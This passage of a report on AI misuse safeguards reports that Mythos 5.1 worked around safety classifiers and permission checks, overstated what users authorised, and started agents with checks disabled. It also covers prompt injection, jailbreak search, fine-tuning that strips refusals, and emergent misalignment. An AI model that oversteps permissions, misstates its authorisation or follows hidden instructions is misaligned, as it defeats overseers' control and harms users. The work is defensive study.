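OpenAI planned next to extend these functions to Daybreak Blue, its lower tier of vetted access. In late November, Blue users still had Astra's standard safeguards, and OpenAI offered reduced refusals on Astra only to organisations in the higher tier, Daybreak Red. Those organisations also get the standard safeguards until someone switches Daybreak on. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so two people on the same ChatGPT plan may get different answers.

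### What vetting checks and misses

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results of a company test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each under the safeguards of different tiers.

| Access | Who can apply | Main checks | Result of 50 attempts |
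|---|---|---|---|
| General | No application | None specific to cybersecurity | Safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration; description of the work; secure sign-in | Safeguards blocked 46 at some point; 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional security testing; background checks; company-controlled devices | No blocks; 34 succeeded |
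| Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government; further device controls | No separate result |

The Red Team success rate of 68% is almost the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model with no safeguards. Some real-time blocks remain in that tier, for example on deploying ransomware, but they made no difference in this test. Protection in that tier therefore depends mainly on choosing the right customers and monitoring what they do.

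Individuals who apply to Anthropic for access must show government-issued photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI requires individual applicants to verify their identity and use a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. These checks help confirm an applicant's identity but can't show how that person will behave once approved.

Some of the evidence also consists of the applicant's own statements. An in-house red team, which attacks its employer's systems to find weaknesses, has to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. The model can't verify that approval when a request arrives. In tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

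Anthropic therefore normally requires participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. It makes exceptions for organisations already exempt from data retention. Only these organisations can currently join through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that doesn't yet support human review of automated warnings. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control, which may reduce the need for such exemptions.

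Vetting a company also does little good if its staff share their access. In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group gained access partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it had no indication of activity beyond the contractor's environment. A security key would not have kept the group out if its holder had helped them. Limits on devices and network connections make sharing harder, and monitoring may reveal it.

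Vetting can also shut out people with a legitimate need. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user on OpenAI's community forum describes passing the identity check, then getting a message that could mean either failed verification or ineligibility. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) is a similar complaint from someone who previously had access. These individual accounts don't show how often such mistakes happen. But a mistaken rejection can do more harm than one false refusal, because it affects all the work the person needed access for.

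Clearer rules would help applicants understand a rejection. Anthropic publishes the documents it expects from each kind of Red Team applicant, such as a testing accreditation or a redacted report. OpenAI lists broader factors, including an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity generally, which leave more to judgement and make the outcome harder to predict.

### The handover to other companies

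Many people use a model through a product built by a company other than the model's developer. Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on a general-purpose model by writing instructions, connecting its customer records and adding a tool that issues refunds. The model's developer tested whether the model refuses dangerous requests but has never seen the refund tool. The travel company tested whether refunds work, and may assume that the model will detect suspicious ones. If the assistant refunds the wrong person, neither company may have been responsible for preventing the mistake.

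Developers can't test every product built on their models. Anthropic says its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 focuses largely on the model itself, in a variety of set-ups, rather than on differences caused by particular apps.

In *AI Guardrails Are Not Access Controls* (Alspach, 2026), Mateo Barraza warns that people sometimes assume model providers have built in controls over who may see which data. Barraza runs CyberQP, a company that sells such controls, but the distinction between guardrails and access controls is sound, because a model's developer doesn't know which employees may open a payroll file. Kale (2026) argues similarly in *The waitlist is not the control* that a supplier admitting a customer to a restricted cybersecurity model doesn't make that customer ready to use it.

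The vetted programmes restrict the handover. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak access in products for customers or other outsiders. Anthropic allows two kinds of outside use, each with separate approval. A security firm's staff can use Claude and give customers only finished work that the staff have reviewed, or a firm can sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model are not yet eligible. Applicants must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. These rules make responsibility clearer, but they apply only to special cybersecurity access.

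### When the system acts as well as answers

An agent reads emails, web pages and files that nobody has vetted. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a command in this material, hoping the agent will follow it as if it came from the user. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden command to forward a company's internal messages. The user has asked only for a summary of the inbox, so a filter on the user's request would not detect the attack.

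How often such attacks succeed depends greatly on the test. The security company Gray Swan, working with British and American government institutes and model developers, built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 24% to 53% chance against most models from other developers. Gray Swan then trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and let it make 200 attempts at each. Against Fable, 56.87% of these attempts succeeded. Adding probes that check incoming material for hidden instructions reduced the rate to 12.80%, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

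The attacker in the second test had unusual advantages, because it had trained on the same scenarios and could keep trying without getting caught. The test is still stronger evidence than the benchmark about attackers who prepare an attack for a particular product.

Fable's own safeguards contributed to the result. Its cybersecurity classifier sent about 64% of the requests in the second test to Opus 4.8, an older model. Without the extra probes, all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. A fallback meant to limit misuse can make an innocent user's agent easier to hijack, so developers need to test the fallback model as part of the product.

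Just as harm can build up over several chat messages, it can come from a series of harmless-looking actions, as Koch points out in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026). An agent may have permission to read a confidential contract and to send email, yet sending the contract to a competitor would be a serious breach. To detect this, a check must track earlier actions and the data involved.

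Text filters also lack some of the information needed to judge an action. The sentence "I have updated the customer's address" is harmless, but the agent may have updated the wrong customer's address or a record the user isn't allowed to change. Koch cites research showing that a model that behaves safely in text doesn't reliably do so when it uses tools.

### Guardrails for actions

The first protection is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture argued at an October event that agents should not automatically inherit the access rights of the employees using them (MeriTalk, *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, 2026). An agent that summarises invoices does not need permission to delete them, even if the employee using it has that permission.

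Software can restrict the form an action takes. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a system in which the model never changes company records directly. It chooses from a list of actions that the current user may perform, each with defined fields, such as a customer number and a date. Before anything changes, software checks that the required fields are present and that their values obey the company's rules. If a name could refer to two customers, the system asks which one the user means. Sensitive actions wait for a person to confirm them, and the company's existing application carries them out under its usual rules.

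Sohail and Haider tried the system on 25 scenarios in a working business application. It completed 23 and safely stopped the other two. A version with some of the safety layers switched off completed only 17. The full system did better partly because its checks returned specific error messages, which helped the model correct its mistakes. The application's existing permission checks caught most unsafe actions even without the new layers, but they missed two changes to the wrong record. The user had permission to make these changes and the data were in the right format, so only asking the user could have caught them. The researchers tested their own system on few scenarios, so the result shows that the design can work but not how often it would fail in wider use.

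Asking a person to confirm every step would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. At the same October event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human must always be involved, while Rojas doubted that agencies have enough staff for that. A reasonable compromise is to require confirmation for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse and let software check the rest.

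These controls should run outside the model, where it can't change them. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. They still show why a guardrail shouldn't rely on what the model says it is allowed to do.

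Anthropic's coding agent has an outside layer of this kind in its default mode, which combines the probes for hidden instructions with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. In a test of 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, 2.64% of attempts against Fable succeeded without these two safeguards, and none succeeded with both switched on. The attacks came from earlier testing against Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not adapted to this defence.

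### Paying an invoice

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a €7,200 invoice that arrived by email. The supplier is genuine, but someone has altered the file and added hidden text telling the agent to send the money to a different bank account. Koch's method offers a way to decide where each control belongs. It has five steps:

1. State the objective. Here, the company should pay only approved suppliers, and only what it owes them.
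2. Rewrite the objective as one or more precise controls.
3. Judge whether software can enforce each control while the agent works.
4. Assign the control to one or more layers: governance objectives, design-time limits, runtime checks, or assurance such as audits.
5. Name the evidence the control will produce and the person or team responsible for it.

Koch writes each control as a list of seven parts:

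κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

In the rule on approved suppliers, *a* is the actor (the payment agent) and *x* is the type of action (creating a payment). *r* is what the action affects (the company's money), and the condition *φ* is that the supplier is on the approved list. The decision *δ* is to allow or deny the payment, the evidence *ε* is a signed record of the check, and the owner *o* is the accounts department.

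The third step is to ask whether the harm must be stopped in advance, whether software can get the relevant facts in time, and whether the rule is clear enough to apply without much judgement. It also matters how hard a mistake is to undo and whether the check leaves clear evidence. The supplier rule does well on all of these. Checking whether the supplier charged a fair price does badly because it requires judgement, so it should be left to a human reviewer or a later audit.

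Koch's own example is an agent that drafts purchase orders, with human approval above an illustrative limit of €5,000. Applied to the invoice, with the same limit, the method could produce these controls:

| Point in the task | Control | Layer | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | Permission to read invoices and propose payments, but not to edit supplier records or release money | Design-time | List of permissions; log of denied actions | IT security |
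| Reading the invoice | Probe that looks for hidden instructions | Runtime | Probe result | Team that built the agent |
| Proposing the payment | Fields for supplier number, invoice number and amount, but none for a bank account | Design-time and runtime | Copy of the proposal | Payment software team |
| Checking the proposal | Supplier is on the approved list; invoice is unpaid; amount matches the order | Runtime | Signed record of each check | Accounts department |
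| Approving it | Confirmation by an authorised employee, because the amount is over €5,000 | Runtime, with a person | Name, time and approval record | Finance manager |
| Paying | Payment system confirms that the approval matches this payment, then uses the bank account on file | Runtime | Payment log | Finance manager |
| Afterwards | Review of prices, exceptions and unusual patterns | Assurance | Audit report | Internal audit |

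The missing bank account field is the most reliable protection against the hidden instruction. Even if the probe misses the text and the agent obeys it, the agent has nowhere to enter the new account number and no permission to change the supplier's record. The employee who approves the payment should see details taken directly from the payment system, because an agent that has followed the hidden instruction could write a misleading summary.

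Two invoices for €3,600 would each still fall below the approval limit, so the software should also add up recent payments to the same supplier. The agent might also choose the wrong supplier if two approved ones have similar names. Matching the invoice to an order would usually reveal the mistake, and the system should ask the employee if it doesn't.

The company using the agent has to provide almost all these controls, since the model's developer can't see the company's orders or decide who may approve a payment. The developer can supply a model that resists hidden instructions, and perhaps the probe. Naming an owner for each control helps prevent a gap in responsibility at the handover. Koch presents the method as a design aid and has not yet tested it on working agents.

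### Nvidia's agent safety platform

In September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which consists of software and a reference design for controlling agents from outside the model. One part, OpenShell, is open-source software that limits what an agent can reach while it runs. Another, Sentry, monitors the agent from a separate Nvidia processor, so an agent that broke through OpenShell's limits would face a second barrier.

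IT-Online, a technology news site, repeats Nvidia's claims that Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross its boundary, that agents and attackers can't see Sentry, and that OpenShell slows work very little on Nvidia's own Vera processor. The article gives no independent test results for these claims. Nvidia also says more than 100 organisations are working with the technology, which indicates interest but not how well it works. Nvidia sells the processors that Sentry requires, although OpenShell can run on other companies' hardware.

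Separating the watchdog from the agent is a sensible response to the containment failures of 2026 because it reduces what the two barriers have in common. It would help less in the invoice case, because a payment to the wrong approved supplier could stay within the agent's technical limits. The company would still need its own checks on suppliers, amounts and approvals.

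## Fine-tuning, open weights and upkeep after release

A company can change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new examples, such as a law firm's past drafts. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service and run the resulting model on their own servers. Anyone with suitable hardware can also fine-tune an open-weight model. Either way, fine-tuning changes the parameters behind the model's refusals after its developer has finished testing them.

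### How further training weakens refusals

The Frontier Model Forum reports that fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to remove a model's refusals. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites an attack that needed only ten.

Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites research in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Customers may not notice, because they will mostly test whether the model has learned the new task.

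### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, researchers reported that training a model on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In one case, it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning.

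Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns the intent implied by the examples as well as their content. Others attribute the effect to a "misaligned persona" already latent in the model or to the training process itself, and no experiment has yet settled which explanation is right.

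The models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but typically kept refusing openly harmful requests. Models trained to stop refusing complied with such requests without becoming broadly misaligned. A provider that tests only refusals could therefore approve a model that gives dangerous advice to people who asked for nothing harmful.

Researchers have since disagreed about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original researchers chose their eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, compared with 20% on the original eight. They also tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences, comparing copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed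 it in both training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that larger models are more susceptible.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the possible increase had occurred:

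Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here *r* is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* is the rate afterwards. If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, Δ is 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein relied mainly on insecure code, which also produced almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions in the experiments by Domingues and colleagues. Datasets that taught flattery or false statements had much larger effects than a dataset of bad financial advice. The results show that small models aren't safe, but they can't show whether very large models are worse, because none of the eight models had more than 70 billion parameters.

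The individual scores are somewhat uncertain because the team ran each combination of model and dataset only once. Ministral also lost general ability, which may explain part of its high score. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture unchanged, so a different method might affect that model more.

Fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate can also behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of models that had identical rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour, usually deception, differed by more than 0.20. A provider checking a customer's model would need to test several behaviours separately.

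Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents the misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted that it would, because coding skill was still improving when misalignment appeared in the one 32-billion-parameter model they followed through training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task by the time it reached a safe stopping point. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87% by that point.

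Early stopping takes little compute and is worth trying, but it is less convenient than these figures suggest. The researchers found the safe stopping point by comparing each model with a twin trained on good data. A customer who had good data would simply train on that instead. Even when stopped early, one large model responded to hostile prompts much as its fully trained version did. Domingues and colleagues cite other remedies that hid the misalignment until a particular context brought it back.

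### Checks on fine-tuning services

A developer that sells fine-tuning can check the customer, the data and the finished model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests screening users and running classifiers over their datasets. The classifiers can be used to remove harmful examples, send doubtful ones to a human reviewer or reject the whole dataset. The developer can then compare the model's behaviour before and after training. Because the customer's model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can also keep filtering requests and answers.

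Egler and colleagues tested how well such checks detect deliberate attacks. They collected eight published attacks in which every training example looked harmless on its own, so ordinary content moderation of the dataset missed them. Standard safety tests also missed some, because the model misbehaved only when prompted in a particular way.

They then gave the task to an auditing agent, a language model with tools to read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests adapted to what it found. The agent gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. With the best set of tools, it detected 56.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. A standard safety test alone detected 19.4% at the same false-flag rate, and reading the data alone detected 23.1%.

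These figures are less certain than they look because the 1% false-flag rate represents one flag in 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models. With a threshold high enough to avoid that flag, the agent detected only 6.2% of the attacks. Even if the original figures are accurate, most flags would be false when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the audit would catch five or six and flag about 100 harmless ones.

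Some of those flags would still be useful. Egler and colleagues attribute part of the error to harmless jobs that had unintentionally weakened the model, which a customer would presumably want to know. Their agent had difficulty telling this damage from an attack, and a provider may want to warn the customer in the first case and close the account in the second.

Filters that stay in place after fine-tuning have limits too. A text filter may not recognise harmful content if the model has learned to exchange it in coded form. Activation probes depend on the model's internal states, which fine-tuning can change, so a service with thousands of customers' models would have to retrain its probes often, or at least check that they still work.

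OpenAI will stop letting customers start fine-tuning jobs themselves after 6 January 2027, according to its schedule of discontinued products. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's community forum. The poster guessed that the company wanted to save money. The change removes one route for attacks, but customers who still need fine-tuning may turn to open-weight models, where no provider checks their data.

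### When the weights are public or stolen

A downloaded or stolen copy of the weights comes only with the safeguards in its parameters, and its holder can retrain those.

| Safeguard | Customer's model on the developer's servers | Downloaded or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | Still apply | None |
| Filters and logs | Can still apply | Only if the new operator adds them |
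| Trained refusals | Fine-tuning can weaken them, but the developer can test the result | The holder can train them away |
| Hazardous knowledge left out of training | A customer's data could restore some of it | Harder to undo than refusals, but not permanent |
| Repairs and withdrawal | The developer can update or shut down the model | Existing copies stay as they are |

Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 report that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model. This stops many casual users, but a determined person can look for a copy stored elsewhere. The developer also can't force companies that built products on the model to install a corrected version. Attackers can study an open model privately to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

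People already misuse modified open models. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that altered open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This finding concerns image models, so it is weak evidence of how often people use modified language models to plan attacks.

Developers are trying to make open models tamper-resistant, so that harmful retraining fails or costs too much. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This test is useful because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into instead of how the released version behaves. But it covers only the training methods OpenAI tried, and others can keep developing better ones for years.

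Filtering the training data has held up better than protections added later, but Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question how well tamper resistance works in practice. Researchers still can't reliably measure how much retraining a model would withstand.

Stolen weights could be more dangerous than openly released ones. Before an open release, a developer can test what happens when someone retrains the model, and can withhold it if the result is too dangerous. A developer that plans to keep the weights private may instead rely on filters and account checks, which a thief wouldn't face. Closed models are also more capable on average.

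Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, such as states. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Some improvements could be made quickly, but securing the supply of hardware would probably take years. Companies may also need help from governments, which have classified information about threats.

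### How long a closed model's safeguards delay misuse

Even if nobody steals a closed model or gets past its safeguards, an open model with similar abilities will probably appear later. Bengio and colleagues put the delay at less than a year in February 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated about four months in May. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models trailed by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

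A closed model's safeguards therefore delay access to a given ability more than they prevent it. If the institute's range held for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, open-weight models with similar hacking skills could arrive between January and April 2027. From then on, blocking a request to Fable would do much less to stop an attacker who could run one of those models.

The delay could be longer, because benchmarks average many skills and an open model may lag further behind in the one that matters for a particular attack. Its developer might also filter the training data or decide not to publish the weights, and an attacker needs the hardware and skill to run a large model. The delay could also be shorter, because someone might find a jailbreak for the closed model well before an open equivalent exists.

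A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Organisations with trusted access can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have similar tools. That time helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders usually take longer to prepare. Safeguards also still matter after open models catch up, because by then the closed developer will probably have a more capable model to protect.

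The shrinking gap makes it harder to decide when an open release is acceptable. One approach is to estimate the release's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of models and other technologies people can already use. If a similar model is already public, the added danger may be small. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, a developer could find every step acceptable without anyone approving the total increase in risk.

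Openness also has substantial benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small companies and poorer countries can only build on someone else's. They can adapt an open model to a minority language or to medical notes, and run it on their own computers without sending private data to another company. Outsiders can also examine the model for flaws, though they may not find them. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, for example, Domingues and colleagues could compare eight models only because the developers had published the weights. For models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the risk.

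### Finding and repairing weaknesses

The one lasting advantage of a closed model is that its developer can keep repairing the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a "cat and mouse" game, because developers usually need an example of a successful attack before they can train against it, and they have to repeat the process for each new bypass.

The developer first has to find out that a bypass exists. It may see in its logs that flagged requests have risen or that people are trying different methods, or outside researchers may report a bypass. Some companies encourage these reports with bug bounties, which pay for newly discovered weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that such programmes set rewards in advance, define which weaknesses qualify and have a procedure for verifying reports. A bounty works best for people who would rather be paid than use the bypass, so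 developers still need to monitor for people who would never report one.

Next, the developer reproduces the bypass to check whether the answer was really harmful and to find which layer failed. The safeguards may miss a request because of a gap in the classifier's training examples, an omission in the written policy or an error in the software that connects the layers. Each needs a different repair. For example, retraining a classifier won't help if the software doesn't act on its output.

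Developers can sometimes repair an external filter quickly, as Anthropic did when it retrained the biology classifier within weeks. Until the repair is ready, they can lower a threshold or close the accounts involved. Closing an account leaves the weakness in place, and the same person may return under another name. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests identity checks that make it hard to open several accounts, at least for users who face fewer restrictions.

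Developers have to test their safeguards after every repair. They should try variations of the new attack and repeat older ones, since a change that closes one gap can open another. They should also check that false refusals haven't increased. Some developers write down in advance what their safeguards need to stay effective. Anthropic's report on the safeguards for Claude 4, for example, included a set of continuing operating requirements.

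The last step is to tell others. Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes, so a bypass found in one model may work on others. The Frontier Model Forum has announced an information-sharing agreement and recommends clear channels for outside researchers to report problems. Deciding how much to share is difficult, because a warning without details may not help another company reproduce the problem, but a full description could help attackers if it leaks.

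The Forum presents most of these measures as options, so its recommendations aren't evidence that every member uses them or that they work. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing how long they take to reproduce and fix a reported bypass, and how often a fixed bypass works again.

When someone finds a flaw in an open-weight model, the developer cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded. It can publish a better version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. Companies that use the model in their own products can still update their filters if they learn of the flaw.

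### Safeguards lost by accident

Upkeep also has to cover changes unrelated to attacks. When a developer replaces a model, the product can look the same to users, but a filter threshold set for the old model may let through more harmful answers, and a standing instruction may have less effect than before.

Customers face similar problems when a supplier changes its services. OpenAI plans to shut down Agent Builder, a tool for making agents, on 30 November 2026 and directs users to two replacements. A company that moves its agent has to recreate the permission limits and approval steps as well as the functions people see. If it copies only those functions, the agent may pass every test of usefulness but lack a safeguard it had before.

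Under the same schedule, OpenAI is ending its own evaluation tools on that date and recommends another product, Promptfoo. A company that kept its safety tests there could lose them just when it needs to check a rebuilt agent. Owners of fine-tuned models will face similar work when OpenAI retires the underlying models, because the replacements will need the full set of safety tests again, even if the training data haven't changed.

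## How safeguards are tested

To test a safeguard, a developer first has to decide what it must stop and who might try to get past it. The AI Security Institute makes this the first of five steps in its process for evaluating protection against misuse. Suppose a company's terms of use forbid people to carry out cyberattacks with its chat assistant. The company could apply the five steps like this:

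1. State the requirement. The company turns its rule for users into a rule for the safeguards, naming the attacker and any assumptions. For example, the safeguards must prevent a lone criminal with $1,000 and no specialist training from getting usable help to break into a business's network. The company assumes that the criminal has an ordinary account and hasn't stolen the weights.
2. Plan the safeguards. Refusal training and classifiers would act on the criminal's requests, identity checks would make it harder to open several accounts, and log searches would help keep the other measures effective.
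3. Gather evidence. Staff and outsiders attack individual safeguards and the complete stack, and document the results.
4. Plan reassessment. The company might repeat its tests every three months, and also whenever it changes the model or learns of a new jailbreak.
5. Judge whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The company writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. The institute recommends asking outsiders to criticise this document and publishing a version of it, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

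The budget and the three-month interval are illustrations, not the institute's figures. The last step needs this kind of detail because evidence can contradict a precise requirement much more easily than a general claim that a product is "robust". For example, if testers can find a reliable jailbreak for $200, the company has not met its requirement.

An assistant that refuses everything would satisfy a requirement that covers only harm, so the company should also limit false refusals.

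*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out the process and includes a template, because the institute wants developers to present their results in similar ways. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example safety case to help developers turn test results into a decision.

### Kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather comes from a fixed prompt set, a list of requests that testers send to every model in the same form. They can easily repeat the test after an update. But if the requests have leaked into a model's training data, the model may do well by recognising them. The test also doesn't cover how an attacker would respond to a refusal.

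In expert red-teaming, skilled people attack the system and change their approach as they learn how it responds. This is closer to a serious attack, but the result depends on who the experts are and how long they work, so a second team might find weaknesses the first one missed.

Automated search uses software to generate and try many attacks. People can't read all the answers, so another program usually judges them, and its mistakes affect the result.

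Bounties bring in more people than a company could employ, and more ideas. But if nobody claims the reward, it may be because the safeguards are strong or because the reward is too small.

Outside reviewers can gather evidence themselves or assess what the developer has gathered. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. This kind of exchange makes it harder for a company to choose only tests that its own model passes. But the reviewers were competitors, and each still decided which tests to run.

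### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The research group FAR.AI used automated search and expert knowledge to compare the safeguards of leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report tests of seven model versions from four companies, run in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. The versions were Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 and 4.3.

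The testers wrote 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, each rated by two outside experts. The other half were less technical but had a plainly harmful purpose. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in any one domain.

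The team built the attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. These can form over 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

Trying all 1,500 variants on every goal would have taken 540,000 requests per model, so the testers screened the variants in stages. They first tried each variant on eight goals in each domain and dropped any that failed on more than half of the goals. They then tried the remaining variants on 24 new goals with the same pass mark, and tested only those that passed on the full set of 72.

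| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-built variants | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random variants worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the rates were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the variants to either model, and tailored variants might work even more often.

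The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Ten of the expert's variants worked in biology against Grok 4.3 and none did against Grok 4.5, but the newer version was about as vulnerable or more so in the other four domains.

A fixed prompt set would have missed much of this. When the testers asked directly for each of the 360 harmful goals, up to ten times, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each complied with only one, so the difference in their safety appeared only under attack.

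By a rough check, Grok 4.5 and Gemini would both fail the earlier requirement about a criminal with $1,000. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search in the cyber domain would cost about $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would pass this particular test. These costs are higher than the overall ones in the table because the attacker needs a jailbreak for one chosen domain. They also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. For anyone else, they show how the models compare but not what an attack would cost.

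Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of these four models. In biology, Grok and Gemini blocked 81% to 100% of direct requests before the model began to answer, more than in any other domain. Gemini blocked fewer than 3% this way in every other domain. This suggests that a separate filter helps, although GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood the attacks in chemistry and explosives, where it rarely blocked direct requests before answering.

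### Errors in the grading

A smaller language model graded each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. To check the grader, five members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of successful ones.

This miss rate probably makes the counts too low, because a variant must score at least 75% to count as universal. If a variant really works on 90% of the goals and the grader misses successes at the average rate, the variant would score about 69% and wouldn't count. In biology, where the grader missed a third of successes, even a variant that worked every time would score only about 67%. The misses can't be spread quite so evenly, since ten variants did reach 75% in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than it first appears.

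Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not change the ranking, which is reasonable given the size of the gaps. They could not measure the miss rate for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the 200 answers they labelled from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no successful attacks. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Some may have been detailed but wrong, and so less useful to an attacker.

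### What "none found" means

A test that finds no jailbreaks can only set an upper limit on how common they are. Let *p* be the share of all variants that would work against a model. The chance that 1,000 random draws include no working variant is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

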